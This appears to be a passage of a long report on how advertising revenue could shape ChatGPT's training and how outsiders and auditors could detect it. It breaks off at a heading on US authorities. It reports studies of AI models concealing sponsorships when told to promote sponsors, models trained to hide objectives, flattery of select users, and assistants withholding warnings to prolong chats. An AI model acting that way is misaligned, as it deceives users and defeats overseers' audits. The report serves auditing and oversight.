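A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users who see no ads, so that the company can compare them with everyone else. OpenAI may already have one. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI said at the Cannes Lions advertising festival that ads hadn't measurably changed how people use the app.

The smallest change a holdout can detect depends on its size. Suppose the number of messages per user has a standard deviation twice its average, which is plausible because a few people write a great deal. If the holdout has n users and the comparison group is much larger, the standard error is about 2/√n times the average. With 10,000 users that is 2%, so a change of less than about 4% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With a million users, the company could detect a change of about 0.4%. Withholding ads from 1% of the people who would otherwise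 see them would cost OpenAI about $10 million a year at August's pace.

But a holdout can't reveal an engagement incentive in the answer model if people with and without ads use the same model. If OpenAI released a model that ended every rug answer with a teaser, both groups would see the teaser and might write the same number of extra messages, so the comparison would show no difference. OpenAI's statement at Cannes, even if accurate, is therefore about how people respond to ads and doesn't show whether ad income has affected the model.

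The company can still use the holdout to protect training by taking user feedback and A/B test results only from people who see no ads. Reactions to ads then couldn't influence the model. The company would have less feedback, and it would have to choose the group at random. OpenAI couldn't use its existing ad-free users, because they either pay or accepted fewer free messages to avoid ads. This arrangement also wouldn't catch a teaser that works equally well on people with and without ads.

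### Goals and pay

Engineers whose bonuses depend on ad income have a personal reason to look for ways around every other rule. The company can remove that reason by tying the bonuses of people who work on the answer model to other goals. But it then loses a simple way to make everyone care about a business it says its mission requires.

Separating ads from training isn't easy. OpenAI's job listing *Software Engineer, Ad Formats* describes a monetization team that spans engineering, product, research and design. People may work on ads for a year and then on ChatGPT, and they will remember what earned money. Shares are a bigger problem. An employee who owns part of a company that is preparing for a stock market listing gains from higher ad income, even if the company keeps ad targets out of bonuses and performance reviews.

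A rule about ad income also wouldn't stop managers from asking for more daily users to meet a revenue target, much as Google's ads team asked for more queries.

### When return visits mean both usefulness and income

Even if all of these rules keep a revenue figure away from the answer model, much of the pressure can remain, because return visits bring in money and are also a fair sign that an assistant is useful. In an example with invented numbers, a company tests three candidate models on 1,000 users each, and each user who returns the next week sends eight messages.

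| Candidate | Users who return | Ad income per 1,000 messages | Ad income that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | $1.25 | $6.00 |
| B | 620 | $1.25 | $6.20 |
| C | 600 | $1.40 | $6.72 |

C earns the most, perhaps because it mentions more products, so a reviewer who wants the most income chooses it. If the company hides the income figures, the reviewer instead chooses B, which has the most return visits. Hiding the figures therefore prevents one distortion. But B also earns more than A, and when models earn the same income per message, ranking them by return visits gives the same order as ranking them by income. So even without the income figures, the reviewer makes the same choice between A and B as the finance team would have.

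Whether B is the right choice depends on why those 20 extra people came back. They may have got the stain out and returned with a question about their taxes, or the first answer may have left something out.

Return visits give the company one of its few ways to notice that people find an assistant tiresome, so looking at what people return for is better than ignoring the visits. Someone who comes back with a new problem probably trusted the last answer, while someone who asks about the same problem again may have received an incomplete one. This distinction would catch many cases where the assistant withheld a warning. It would miss lonely users who bring a new subject every evening and are doing worse for it. The company would have to ask such users, weeks later, whether the conversations had helped.

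Another approach is to use return visits as a minimum and not as a target. Reviewers would reject a candidate that drives people away, then choose among the rest on correctness, safety and completed tasks. In the earlier calculation, choosing the version with the highest retention out of ten increased closing offers by about 0.46 standard deviations per release. Now suppose reviewers reject only candidates whose retention is more than one standard deviation below the average, and choose among the others for reasons unrelated to closing offers. The average retention of the candidates that pass is then 0.29 standard deviations above the overall average, so closing offers increase by only

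0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations.

An assistant that began with offers in 20% of its replies would make them in fewer than 22% after six releases, compared with about 28% if each release were chosen for the highest retention.

This works only if the minimum stays low, because it becomes a target again if managers raise it every quarter. A chatbot also gets no credit under this rule when people come back for good reasons. In Chai Research's tests, the chatbot that avoided replies people disliked had about a quarter more users still active after 30 days. It would have passed, but its developers would have had to justify it with other evidence, such as how much less often people asked for a new reply.

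## What can people outside the company test?

Researchers without inside access can send an assistant prompts, record its replies and ads, and inspect the data that reaches their own devices. If ChatGPT began to leave the warning about wine stains out of its first answer, anyone who had saved its earlier answers could show that the omission was new, but they would struggle to show that ad income was the reason. NYU Stern argues that users can't tell whether a company has adjusted its answers to favour a product unless they can see how it trained the model. This is right about why answers change, but it underestimates users' ability to detect that they have changed.

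No public study found so far compares ChatGPT's engagement habits before and after it began showing ads. The closest studies measure website visits, citations and brand visibility.

### Comparing accounts with and without ads

Researchers can send identical prompts from test accounts that see ads and test accounts that don't. Emma Lurie and three colleagues used test accounts to study the ads themselves. In August 2026 they published results from 91 accounts designed to resemble people of different incomes and racial groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations and found that the ads were clearly separated from the replies. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income in the account's area, so a $50,000 difference meant about 64% lower odds.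 The team couldn't tell why. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) call the study the only audit of ads in a deployed chatbot that they know of.

A similar study could compare the replies, but every ad-free group differs from ordinary free users in some other way:

| Where there are no ads | What else differs |
|---|---|
| Plus and Pro accounts | The models available and the usage limits |
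| Free accounts that refused ads, an option at launch | Fewer messages a day |
| Temporary Chats, according to the marketing agency beBOLD Digital | No memory of earlier conversations |
| Countries without ads | Language, local law and the dates of product releases |

ChatGPT can also route questions to different models, so two replies in the same account may not come from the same one. The closest match for free accounts that show ads is probably free accounts that refused them, if OpenAI still offers that choice. Users who refuse ads may differ from those who accept them, but researchers can set up their own accounts, choose at random which ones refuse ads, and keep them all under the lower message limit.

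Outside testers also need to know how much replies vary by chance. Pouryousef and colleagues describe an older study of Google Search that compared each test account with an identical control account and found personalization in 11.7% of results. An assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice, so a useful test of chat replies compares how often a behavior occurs in each group.

Differences between these groups could show that ads affect replies as the model writes them. But comparing these accounts, like using a holdout group, can't reveal an engagement incentive in a model that everyone shares. A difference between free and Plus accounts wouldn't prove there is such an incentive either, because their models may differ because of cost.

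### Comparing dates

Researchers have to compare replies from different dates to find a habit that a new model brought to all users. OpenAI changes models, system prompts and search features for many reasons, often within weeks of each other, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret.

*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined 206,412 ChatGPT replies tracked for 43 brands and found that brand visibility and citations began to shift on 1 December 2025. It concluded that OpenAI had changed the system to prepare for ads. But in December Altman also called a "code red" and postponed the ads so that staff could improve the chatbot. That work could explain the shift at least as well.

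*How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) reports that citations on questions about brands fell by 41% after ads began in February but recovered by March. The ads were still running in March, so if they caused the fall, something else must have caused the recovery.

A control group helps separate the effect of changing a web page from the growth of the platform that sends it visitors. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) compares visits from ChatGPT to pages that had been changed to appear more often in AI answers with visits to pages that had not. Between January and May 2026, visits to the changed pages grew 6.1 times. Visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5 times, because ChatGPT was sending more people to both groups. Visits to the changed pages therefore grew only 1.75 times as much as visits to the others.

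An October working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, covers unpaid visits that 1,898 websites received from ChatGPT's replies. They used the European Union as a control group because ChatGPT had no ads there until 24 August. In the first 13 weeks of ads, these visits fell by an estimated 5.9% relative to visits from ordinary search and to the trend in the EU. The range, from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%, included zero. After an adjustment for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America, the estimated fall was 7.2% to 8.4%, and the ranges excluded zero.

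This design only works if visits in the two regions would have followed the same trend without ads. Kaiser and Schulze checked the trends before the launch. The countries that got ads showed no clear difference from the EU when they were tested together, but four of the five groups of countries failed the check when tested separately. The combined check also flagged a difference in 49 of 100 simulated launches without ads, while a sound test at the usual 5% level would flag about five. The estimated fall is therefore uncertain. Even if the fall is real, data on visits can't show whether people clicked on ads instead of links in the reply, used ChatGPT less or received replies with fewer links.

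Topics without ads may make a better control group than countries without ads, because comparing topics can reveal a difference even when everyone uses the same model. OpenAI bars ads from conversations about politics or users' own mental or physical health. If training rewarded ad income, closing offers of further help should increase more in answers about rugs and holidays than in answers about elections. Researchers could ask about both kinds of topic before and after each new model is released and compare the changes.

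In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Researchers with saved replies could check whether replies on those topics changed after April. A change might not be due to advertising, because OpenAI might change how ChatGPT discusses medicine or elections for safety reasons. And if training rewarded messages whatever the topic, offers could increase equally in every topic, and comparing topics wouldn't show the increase.

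### Measuring the habits

Asking the assistant about its own incentives is no test. When ads began in February, an AdExchanger writer asked ChatGPT about them, and OpenAI said the answer was wrong, as the headline of AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* records. Researchers have to count what the assistant does instead. Here is one way to test for each of five habits:

| Habit | Test | What could mislead |
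|---|---|---|
| Closing offers | Count replies that end with an offer or a question | Many offers are useful |
| Withheld detail | Accept the offer, then ask judges what belonged in the first answer | Judges may disagree about what a complete answer needs |
| Flattery | Present the same plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and compare the praise | Some tact towards an author is normal |
| Resistance to goodbyes | Write "thanks, that's all" and count replies that try to continue | The user may have overlooked a danger |
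| Drift towards shopping | Ask about problems with free solutions and count the products named | A product may work better |

Benchmarks already cover some of these behaviors. DarkBench tests language models for dark patterns, a term from interface design for features that push people into doing things they wouldn't otherwise do. Its user-retention category tests whether a chatbot tries to make the user see it as a friend. That matters for companion apps but is of little help in detecting a teaser at the end of an answer about rugs. The engagement hooks in *EUDAIMONIA* are closer to that kind of teaser, since they include withholding information that the assistant could have given at once.

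In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that DarkBench uses another language model to judge the replies, so it doesn't show whether people notice the patterns. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily spotted apparent commercial agendas, requests for private information and unfounded agreement. They often missed flattery and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behavior, especially when concentrating on a task. Some people who recognized a pattern still liked the reply because it was comforting or convenient.

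The study had too few participants to show how common these reactions are, but it does give a reason to count the assistant's habits directly instead of relying on complaints. Users might complain if ChatGPT recommended a sponsor out of nowhere, but they could mistake an answer that is slightly too long or too flattering for good service.

A count from a single date is weak evidence about the effect of ads, because models can develop commercial biases without them. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional user profiles and asked for recommendations in 325,000 experiments, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Eight of the models favoured more expensive products for richer users. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.8, which recommended flights to wealthy profiles that cost $198 more on average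 than those it recommended to poor ones. The gap for GPT-5 was $107.

Claude carries no ads, so a gap like this isn't by itself evidence of an advertising incentive. The models may have learned that richer people buy more expensive things and applied this without being asked. When the user asked for the most affordable flight, the gap shrank to about $20 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended the richer user flights that cost $208 more. The work is a preprint, and OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

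### How many replies a test needs

Small changes in a habit are hard to detect. Suppose closing offers rise from 20% of replies to 22%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of replies they need from each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.20 and 0.22 this gives 7.84 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 replies from each version. The number depends mostly on the size of the change:

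| Share with a closing offer rises from 20% to | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 21% | 25,600 |
| 22% | 6,500 |
| 25% | 1,100 |
| 30% | 290 |

Labelling errors increase the number of replies needed. If a judge recognizes 90% of the offers and wrongly marks 5% of the other replies, a rise from 20% to 22% looks like a rise from 22% to 23.7%, and the test needs about 9,600 replies from each version. The comparison between topics needs even more because it uses four groups (two kinds of topic on two dates). To detect an extra rise of two points in the shopping topics, researchers need about 12,800 replies in each group, or 51,000 in all.

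That is feasible, since SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT for a snapshot dated 23 July 2026. But the formula assumes that replies are independent, and replies from one account may not be, because OpenAI could be testing a new version on only some accounts. Suppose researchers collect 71 replies from each of 91 accounts, 6,461 in all, and replies within an account have a correlation of only 0.02. The variance is multiplied by 1 + 70 × 0.02 = 2.4, so the replies carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. Using more accounts with fewer questions each would reduce this loss.

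Some questions nearly always lead the assistant to make an offer, and others hardly ever do. Giving both versions the same questions keeps these differences from adding noise to the comparison.

This comparison requires saved replies from the old model, because nobody outside the company can collect them once the model is retired. A public archive could save full replies to a fixed set of questions every month, along with the date, country, account type and displayed model name. It would cost little compared with the value of the checks it would make possible later.

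### Inspecting the traffic

Researchers can also record the data that passes between ChatGPT's servers and their own device. In the capture Buchodi published, the ads arrived separately from the reply. Ads written by the answer model would normally arrive as part of its text, so this is good evidence that something else supplies them.

The capture is weaker evidence for full serving-time separation, because it covers only what the servers send out. It can't rule out that one server sent the answer model the identity of the winning ad before the model began to write. Researchers can test for that by comparing replies to the same question with and without an ad. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that the same question can bring an ad in one session and none in another. If the ad influenced the answer, the answer should name the advertiser more often in the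 sessions where its ad appears. Researchers would have to use only the first question in each conversation, because after that, a previous answer that named the brand might have prompted the ad.

Traffic doesn't show how the answer model was trained. If the model were trained on ad clicks, its text would still come through the same stream and the ads would arrive separately. The stream would also look the same if the model had learned to save the wine-stain warning for a second message.

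The capture showed some of what OpenAI could measure. The Searchless Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Attribution Revealed*, which dates Buchodi's post to 28 April, describes a chain of four encrypted tokens that OpenAI uses to track clicks and purchases. OpenAI therefore has some of the records it would need to reward replies for sales. Companies that sell ads normally keep such records, and outsiders can't see whether a training team ever receives them.

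Ads can also get into an answer without going through the assistant company's ad system. Assistants can call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 0.57% of them. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label. The assistant reads these ads along with the rest of the tool's output and may repeat one as its own recommendation. Anyone who counts product mentions should record which tools the assistant used, or they may blame its training for an ad that came from an outside tool.

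### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

Some experiments test what models do when a company instructs them to promote its sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (April 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models a system prompt for a travel-booking assistant whose site had sponsorship deals with some airlines. When a user wanted to fly to Mumbai, the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one from another airline for $500 to $700.

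According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The system prompt suggested that the models favour the sponsors but didn't order them to.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May with ten newer open-weight models and two of the original ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. In another experiment, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

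The researchers also found that this kind of measurement easily goes wrong. When they first rebuilt the experiments from the written description alone, they got very different results. The model that judged the replies had too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned no verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original work implied about 65%. In the test of whether models concealed the sponsorship, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and counted that as telling the user. This cut the measured rate of concealment to 3%, against about 96% in the original. A third fault lost the answers of several models. An audit of closing offers could fail in the same ways, so whoever runs one should publish the code and check a sample of the labels by hand.

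GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the new trials, while the original results implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. They couldn't get access to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini.

These experiments measure how often models obey an instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released years before ChatGPT carried ads, recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of the new trials, so a model can behave this way without an advertising incentive in training. A model could refuse every such instruction and still have learned from users' reactions to end its answers with teasers. The results show what could happen if a company put sponsors into its system prompt, which OpenAI says it doesn't do.

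To look for a learned habit, researchers have to test models without a system prompt, as in the personal post on teasers. A habit that persists without one must come from the model itself, but the test doesn't show which part of its training produced it.

Maier and colleagues also tested instructions that users could give. The most effective was a request to begin with a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The table presumably helps because it shows the user both prices before the model recommends anything. Nobody has shown that a similar request would undo a habit learned in training, but researchers could easily test this. They could ask the rug question once in the ordinary way and once with a request for every important warning in the first answer and no offer at the end.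 If the second answer regularly contained warnings missing from the first, the assistant would be leaving out warnings it could have given.

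## What could an auditor with inside access check, and who can require it?

Outside testers can show that an assistant omits the warning about wine stains from its first answer. An auditor with access to the company's records, old models and staff could also find out why. No public report found so far describes such an audit of an assistant that carries ads, but researchers have tried several of the steps separately.

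The auditor should start with the records, because a habit in a model can have many causes and the records narrow them down.

### Where the training data came from

The auditor first lists every source of examples, labels and starting weights for the answer model, and finds out who or what produced each. If another model produced the labels, the auditor must also check what that model was trained on. Otherwise, a classifier trained on ad clicks could be mistaken for a harmless detector of "commercial intent".

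A list of the training data's sources would reveal a small source that tracing a random sample of examples could miss. If the auditor traces 3,000 examples and none of them comes from ads, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 do (3 ÷ 3,000). In a set of ten million examples, that means up to 10,000 could still come from ads, which is about as many as Zhang and colleagues used to teach a model to write ads into its replies.

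Staff can forget a source or leave it out, so the auditor should compare the list of sources with logs of which programs read which databases. If a program that prepares training data opened the table of ad clicks, the company has to explain why. Finding no such access in the logs is reassuring only if the company also logs copies that people export by hand.

### What decided each release

For each release, the auditor needs the list of candidate models, their test results, the figures that the decision-makers saw and the reasons they gave. Decision-makers may see a figure without giving it much weight, so the auditor should look for cases where two measures favored different candidates. For example, if one candidate brought more users back and another solved more of their problems, the company's choice between them is better evidence of what it values than a policy document.

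If the auditor finds 20 such conflicts and the candidate with more return visits won 16, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance. A result that lopsided would occur about 0.6% of the time if both measures counted equally. A company rarely ships 20 new models in a year, but the auditor can include changes to the system prompt and other product settings.

Metrics alone may not show whether revenue influenced a release. At Google in 2019, the evidence that a revenue shortfall had affected releases was in emails. An auditor should therefore read messages between the ads and model teams, check goals and bonus plans, and interview staff without their managers present. The auditor should examine decisions to undo or modify a release just as closely.

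### Shipped models and the ones that lost

If the company has kept its rejected candidate models, the auditor can give them and the shipped model the same prompts and count closing offers, withheld details and the other habits that outsiders test for. The auditor can also run each model without its system prompt and generate as many replies as the test needs.

The hard part is showing that the company's choices caused the difference. In the earlier example of a company that ships the version with the highest retention out of ten, the winner makes more offers than the other candidates by about 0.46 standard deviations on average. But from one release to the next, that gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.92. For an 80% chance of detecting the pattern at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs

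(2.8 × 0.92 ÷ 0.46)² ≈ 31 releases.

With only six releases, the chance is less than one in four, even though six releases were enough in that example to raise offers from 20% to 28% of replies. So a selection effect could change an assistant noticeably and still not show up in this comparison.

An auditor could also use records of smaller experiments. A company that tests many changes a year will have records of which ones increased closing offers, which increased retention and which shipped. With about 85 tested versions, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between offers and retention. Selecting for retention shouldn't make offers more common unless the two are correlated. If they are, the auditor can check the release records to see whether the company acted on the correlation.

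### Running the assistant without its ads

An auditor with inside access can compare users who see ads with a randomly chosen holdout group who don't. This comparison can show whether seeing ads affects replies or usage, and it avoids the differences in message limits and models that complicate outside tests. It can't detect a habit in a model that both groups use.

The auditor can also replay old conversations with all information about ads removed, using the same random numbers as before. If the ad system had no influence, the replies should be the same. Large systems don't always reproduce a reply exactly, so the auditor should first replay some conversations unchanged to see how much the replies vary.

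Qiu and Mei argue for this kind of comparison because looking for brand names in a reply misses what advertising may have removed from it. They also point out that an assistant could favour advertisers when it chooses which documents to read before answering. The reply would look ordinary, and an auditor would need the ranking scores to detect the influence, which outsiders usually can't get. An inside auditor could recalculate the ranking without bids and see whether the assistant would choose different documents.

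If ChatGPT's memory stored a brand that a user first saw in an ad, that brand could affect replies long after the ads stopped. The holdout therefore needs some users who have never seen ads in the product.

If people who see ads write more or react differently, their feedback differs from other users' feedback, but this doesn't show that training has changed. To find out whether the difference matters, the company could train two copies of the same model, one on feedback from everyone and one on the same amount of feedback from the holdout. It would have to repeat this several times, since training runs also differ by chance. The experiment would be expensive, but it would test the feedback route without relying on anyone's account of what happened.

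### Probing the reward model

A reward model gives any reply a score, so an auditor can ask it about replies that no assistant ever wrote. The auditor takes an answer to the rug question, adds one closing sentence at a time and compares the scores. The sentences should have the same length, because reward models often favour longer replies. Here are some invented scores:

| Closing sentence | Score | Chance of being preferred to the neutral sentence |
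|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wool rugs differ, so results may vary a little | 1.0 | – |
| Offer: the assistant can also cover old, dried stains | 1.1 | 52% |
| Hook: one common mistake makes wine stains permanent, and would the user like to know what it is? | 1.2 | 55% |
| Warning: hot water can make wine stains permanent | 1.5 | 62% |

The last column uses the same preference formula as before. The hook scores 0.2 more than the neutral sentence, which is enough to make a habit common if training relies on that difference. But this reward model scores the warning higher still, so it would favour a complete answer over a teaser. The auditor needs both comparisons because, if the hook scored higher than the warning, training would teach the assistant to withhold the warning.

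If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, an auditor needs about 50 pairs to detect a gap of 0.2. Checking the much stricter limit of 0.009 from the earlier screening rules requires about 24,000 pairs, which still takes little computing. The auditor should also separate the results by topic and type of user.

It's harder to remove a warning from the middle of an answer than to add a sentence at the end, because someone has to rewrite the reply, which may change its tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having a language model rewrite each reply twice, first to add a feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions, so any traces of rewriting should be in both. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They didn't test closing hooks, but the method would work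 for those too.

An auditor has to test the company's own reward model, because public ones differ widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On one set of mathematics questions, the rate ranged from 25% to 87% across five models.

These checks work only if the auditor knows which habits to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find others. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, then discards those that fail when the replies are altered to test them. Six candidate biases remained. A search like this might have found the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

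### Telling a bias from a preference

Users may actually like closing offers. The auditor can test this by showing people the same pairs and checking whether their choices match the reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with people's, using 100 pairs of replies for each feature and three people per pair. The reward models preferred replies formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all the features and models, including language models that acted as judges, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

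The researchers traced some of this to the training labels. When only one of two replies contained jargon, the annotators had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the table. An auditor who glanced at the labels would probably not worry about such a small difference, but training can make it matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for longer replies.

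An auditor needs judgments on nearly 800 pairs to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, so a hundred pairs are too few.

People who read a closing hook can't see what the assistant has withheld, so they may prefer the response that contains it. The reward model's scores would then match their preferences, and the comparison would find no bias, although training would still favour teasers. To detect this, an auditor could let people choose, show them the missing warning and ask them to choose again. If many change their minds, the reward model has learned a preference that people don't keep once they know what was withheld. This test works for a missing warning about a rug, but not for harms that only appear after weeks of use.

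If the auditor finds a bias and the company corrects it, the auditor should repeat the whole set of tests, because the correction may be incomplete or make other results worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs of replies in which the one with the unwanted feature was labeled worse, and disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of reducing the preference for length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer reply. In *One Bias After Another*, an attempt to make reward models less agreeable helped in most cases, but one model then accepted wrong suggestions on the mathematics questions 89% of the time, up from 76%.

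If a company stops rewarding its assistant for teasers, the assistant might flatter users more, provided flattery is the next easiest way to earn the same approval.

### Searching the model for a hidden objective

An auditor can also study the finished model for signs of an objective its developers didn't state. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, such as an invented bias toward chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

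*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Some of these behaviours resemble what an audit of an ad-funded assistant would look for, such as always flattering the user or steering conversations so that the user becomes attached to the model.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target model 16 times and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which wrote a variety of opening passages and had the target continue them, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. For the hardest group of targets, it averaged 22.2% across tools. A stronger investigator might do better, but ten guesses is a generous allowance.

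Flattery and attempts at emotional bonding were among the easier behaviours to find because they appeared in ordinary replies. It was much harder to detect a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting. It found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models when it used a tool that made the models write the user's next message, because they tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. This method might also expose an assistant like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which behaved badly only with the 2% of users who rewarded it.

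The agent also misread evidence about a model that became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of the model's conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. An investigator could just as easily see a model habitually end its replies with offers to do more and mistake this for helpfulness.

This work is hard to apply to advertising mainly because the researchers planted each behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which a problem develops more diffusely. Release selection could be such a case. If a company picks the version with slightly more closing offers six times in a row, the final model would make more offers but might contain nothing that corresponds to an aim of keeping people chatting or selling ads. An auditor who searches this model for a hidden objective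 could find none, but that wouldn't clear the company, because the evidence would be in the release records.

### Who can require such an audit

As of December 2026, no law found so far specifically requires a company to show that ad income has stayed out of its model's training. Several existing and proposed powers come near the question:

| Power | What it covers | Does it reach training and release metrics? |
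|---|---|---|
| EU ad repository | Ads, sponsors, target audiences and reach | No |
| EU risk assessments, audits and requests for explanation | Systemic risks from ChatGPT's design and functioning | Possibly, depending on how far they cover the chat function |
| Federal Trade Commission orders of 2025 | How companion chatbots make money from engagement, among other things | In part, through the companies' own answers |
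| Youth AI Privacy Act, a US bill | Chatbot ads shown to minors | No |
| Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 | Catastrophic risk, and the people who audit AI | Not directly |

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on online services that places extra duties on the largest ones. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so nobody has yet seen how they work for an assistant.

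OpenAI will have to publish an archive of the ads it shows. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature* describes a public archive that covers a year and lists sponsors, dates, target audiences and reach. Researchers could use it to see which businesses advertised and to whom, but not what ChatGPT had said above the ad. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* reports that the European Commission was still asking for advice on guidelines for such archives until 2 December.

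TechCentral.ie also notes that OpenAI may be able to avoid the DSA's restriction on ads based on sensitive personal data, because the restriction applies to online platforms and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine.

The duty to assess risks matters more for training. OpenAI must examine how its service and algorithms could harm users' physical and mental well-being, minors and fundamental rights, among other things. An assistant that encourages dependence would fall under well-being. The incomplete rug answer is a harder case, although the DSA counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights. A teaser might become a systemic risk if it appeared in millions of conversations.

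It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million users OpenAI reported in the EU are users of the search function, and that many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. They also say OpenAI must now include its advertising system in the assessment. If the company assessed the ad system but not the answer model, it could describe how it selects ads for the rug owner without explaining how it selected the model that wrote the answer.

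The timing of the assessments could help. OpenAI must carry them out every year and before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on these risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. If the Commission counted a new default model as such a function, OpenAI would have to consider the risks while still choosing between candidate models.

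Independent auditors will check the company's work each year. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that they verify whether the risk assessments and the measures against those risks are adequate, and that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission has issued rules on the steps, methods and report templates for these audits. None of this requires an auditor to look for an engagement incentive, but an auditor could still decide that an assessment of mental well-being is inadequate if it omits the usage figures that OpenAI looks at before a release.

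The Commission has a more direct power under Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It can require a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. On a plain reading, testing includes A/B tests, so the Commission could ask which measures OpenAI compared before it released a model. The regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base, can make the same request. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". OpenAI could use that qualifier to dispute a request about a model's training.

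Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request non-public data through a central portal described by the law firm Hogan Lovells, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for the share of replies with closing offers in every version it tested, and for each version's effect on return visits. Those figures would supply most of the data needed for the comparison of shipped and rejected models. OpenAI could object that they are trade secrets, and the DSA lets companies ask regulators to amend requests on that ground.

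### What US authorities can do

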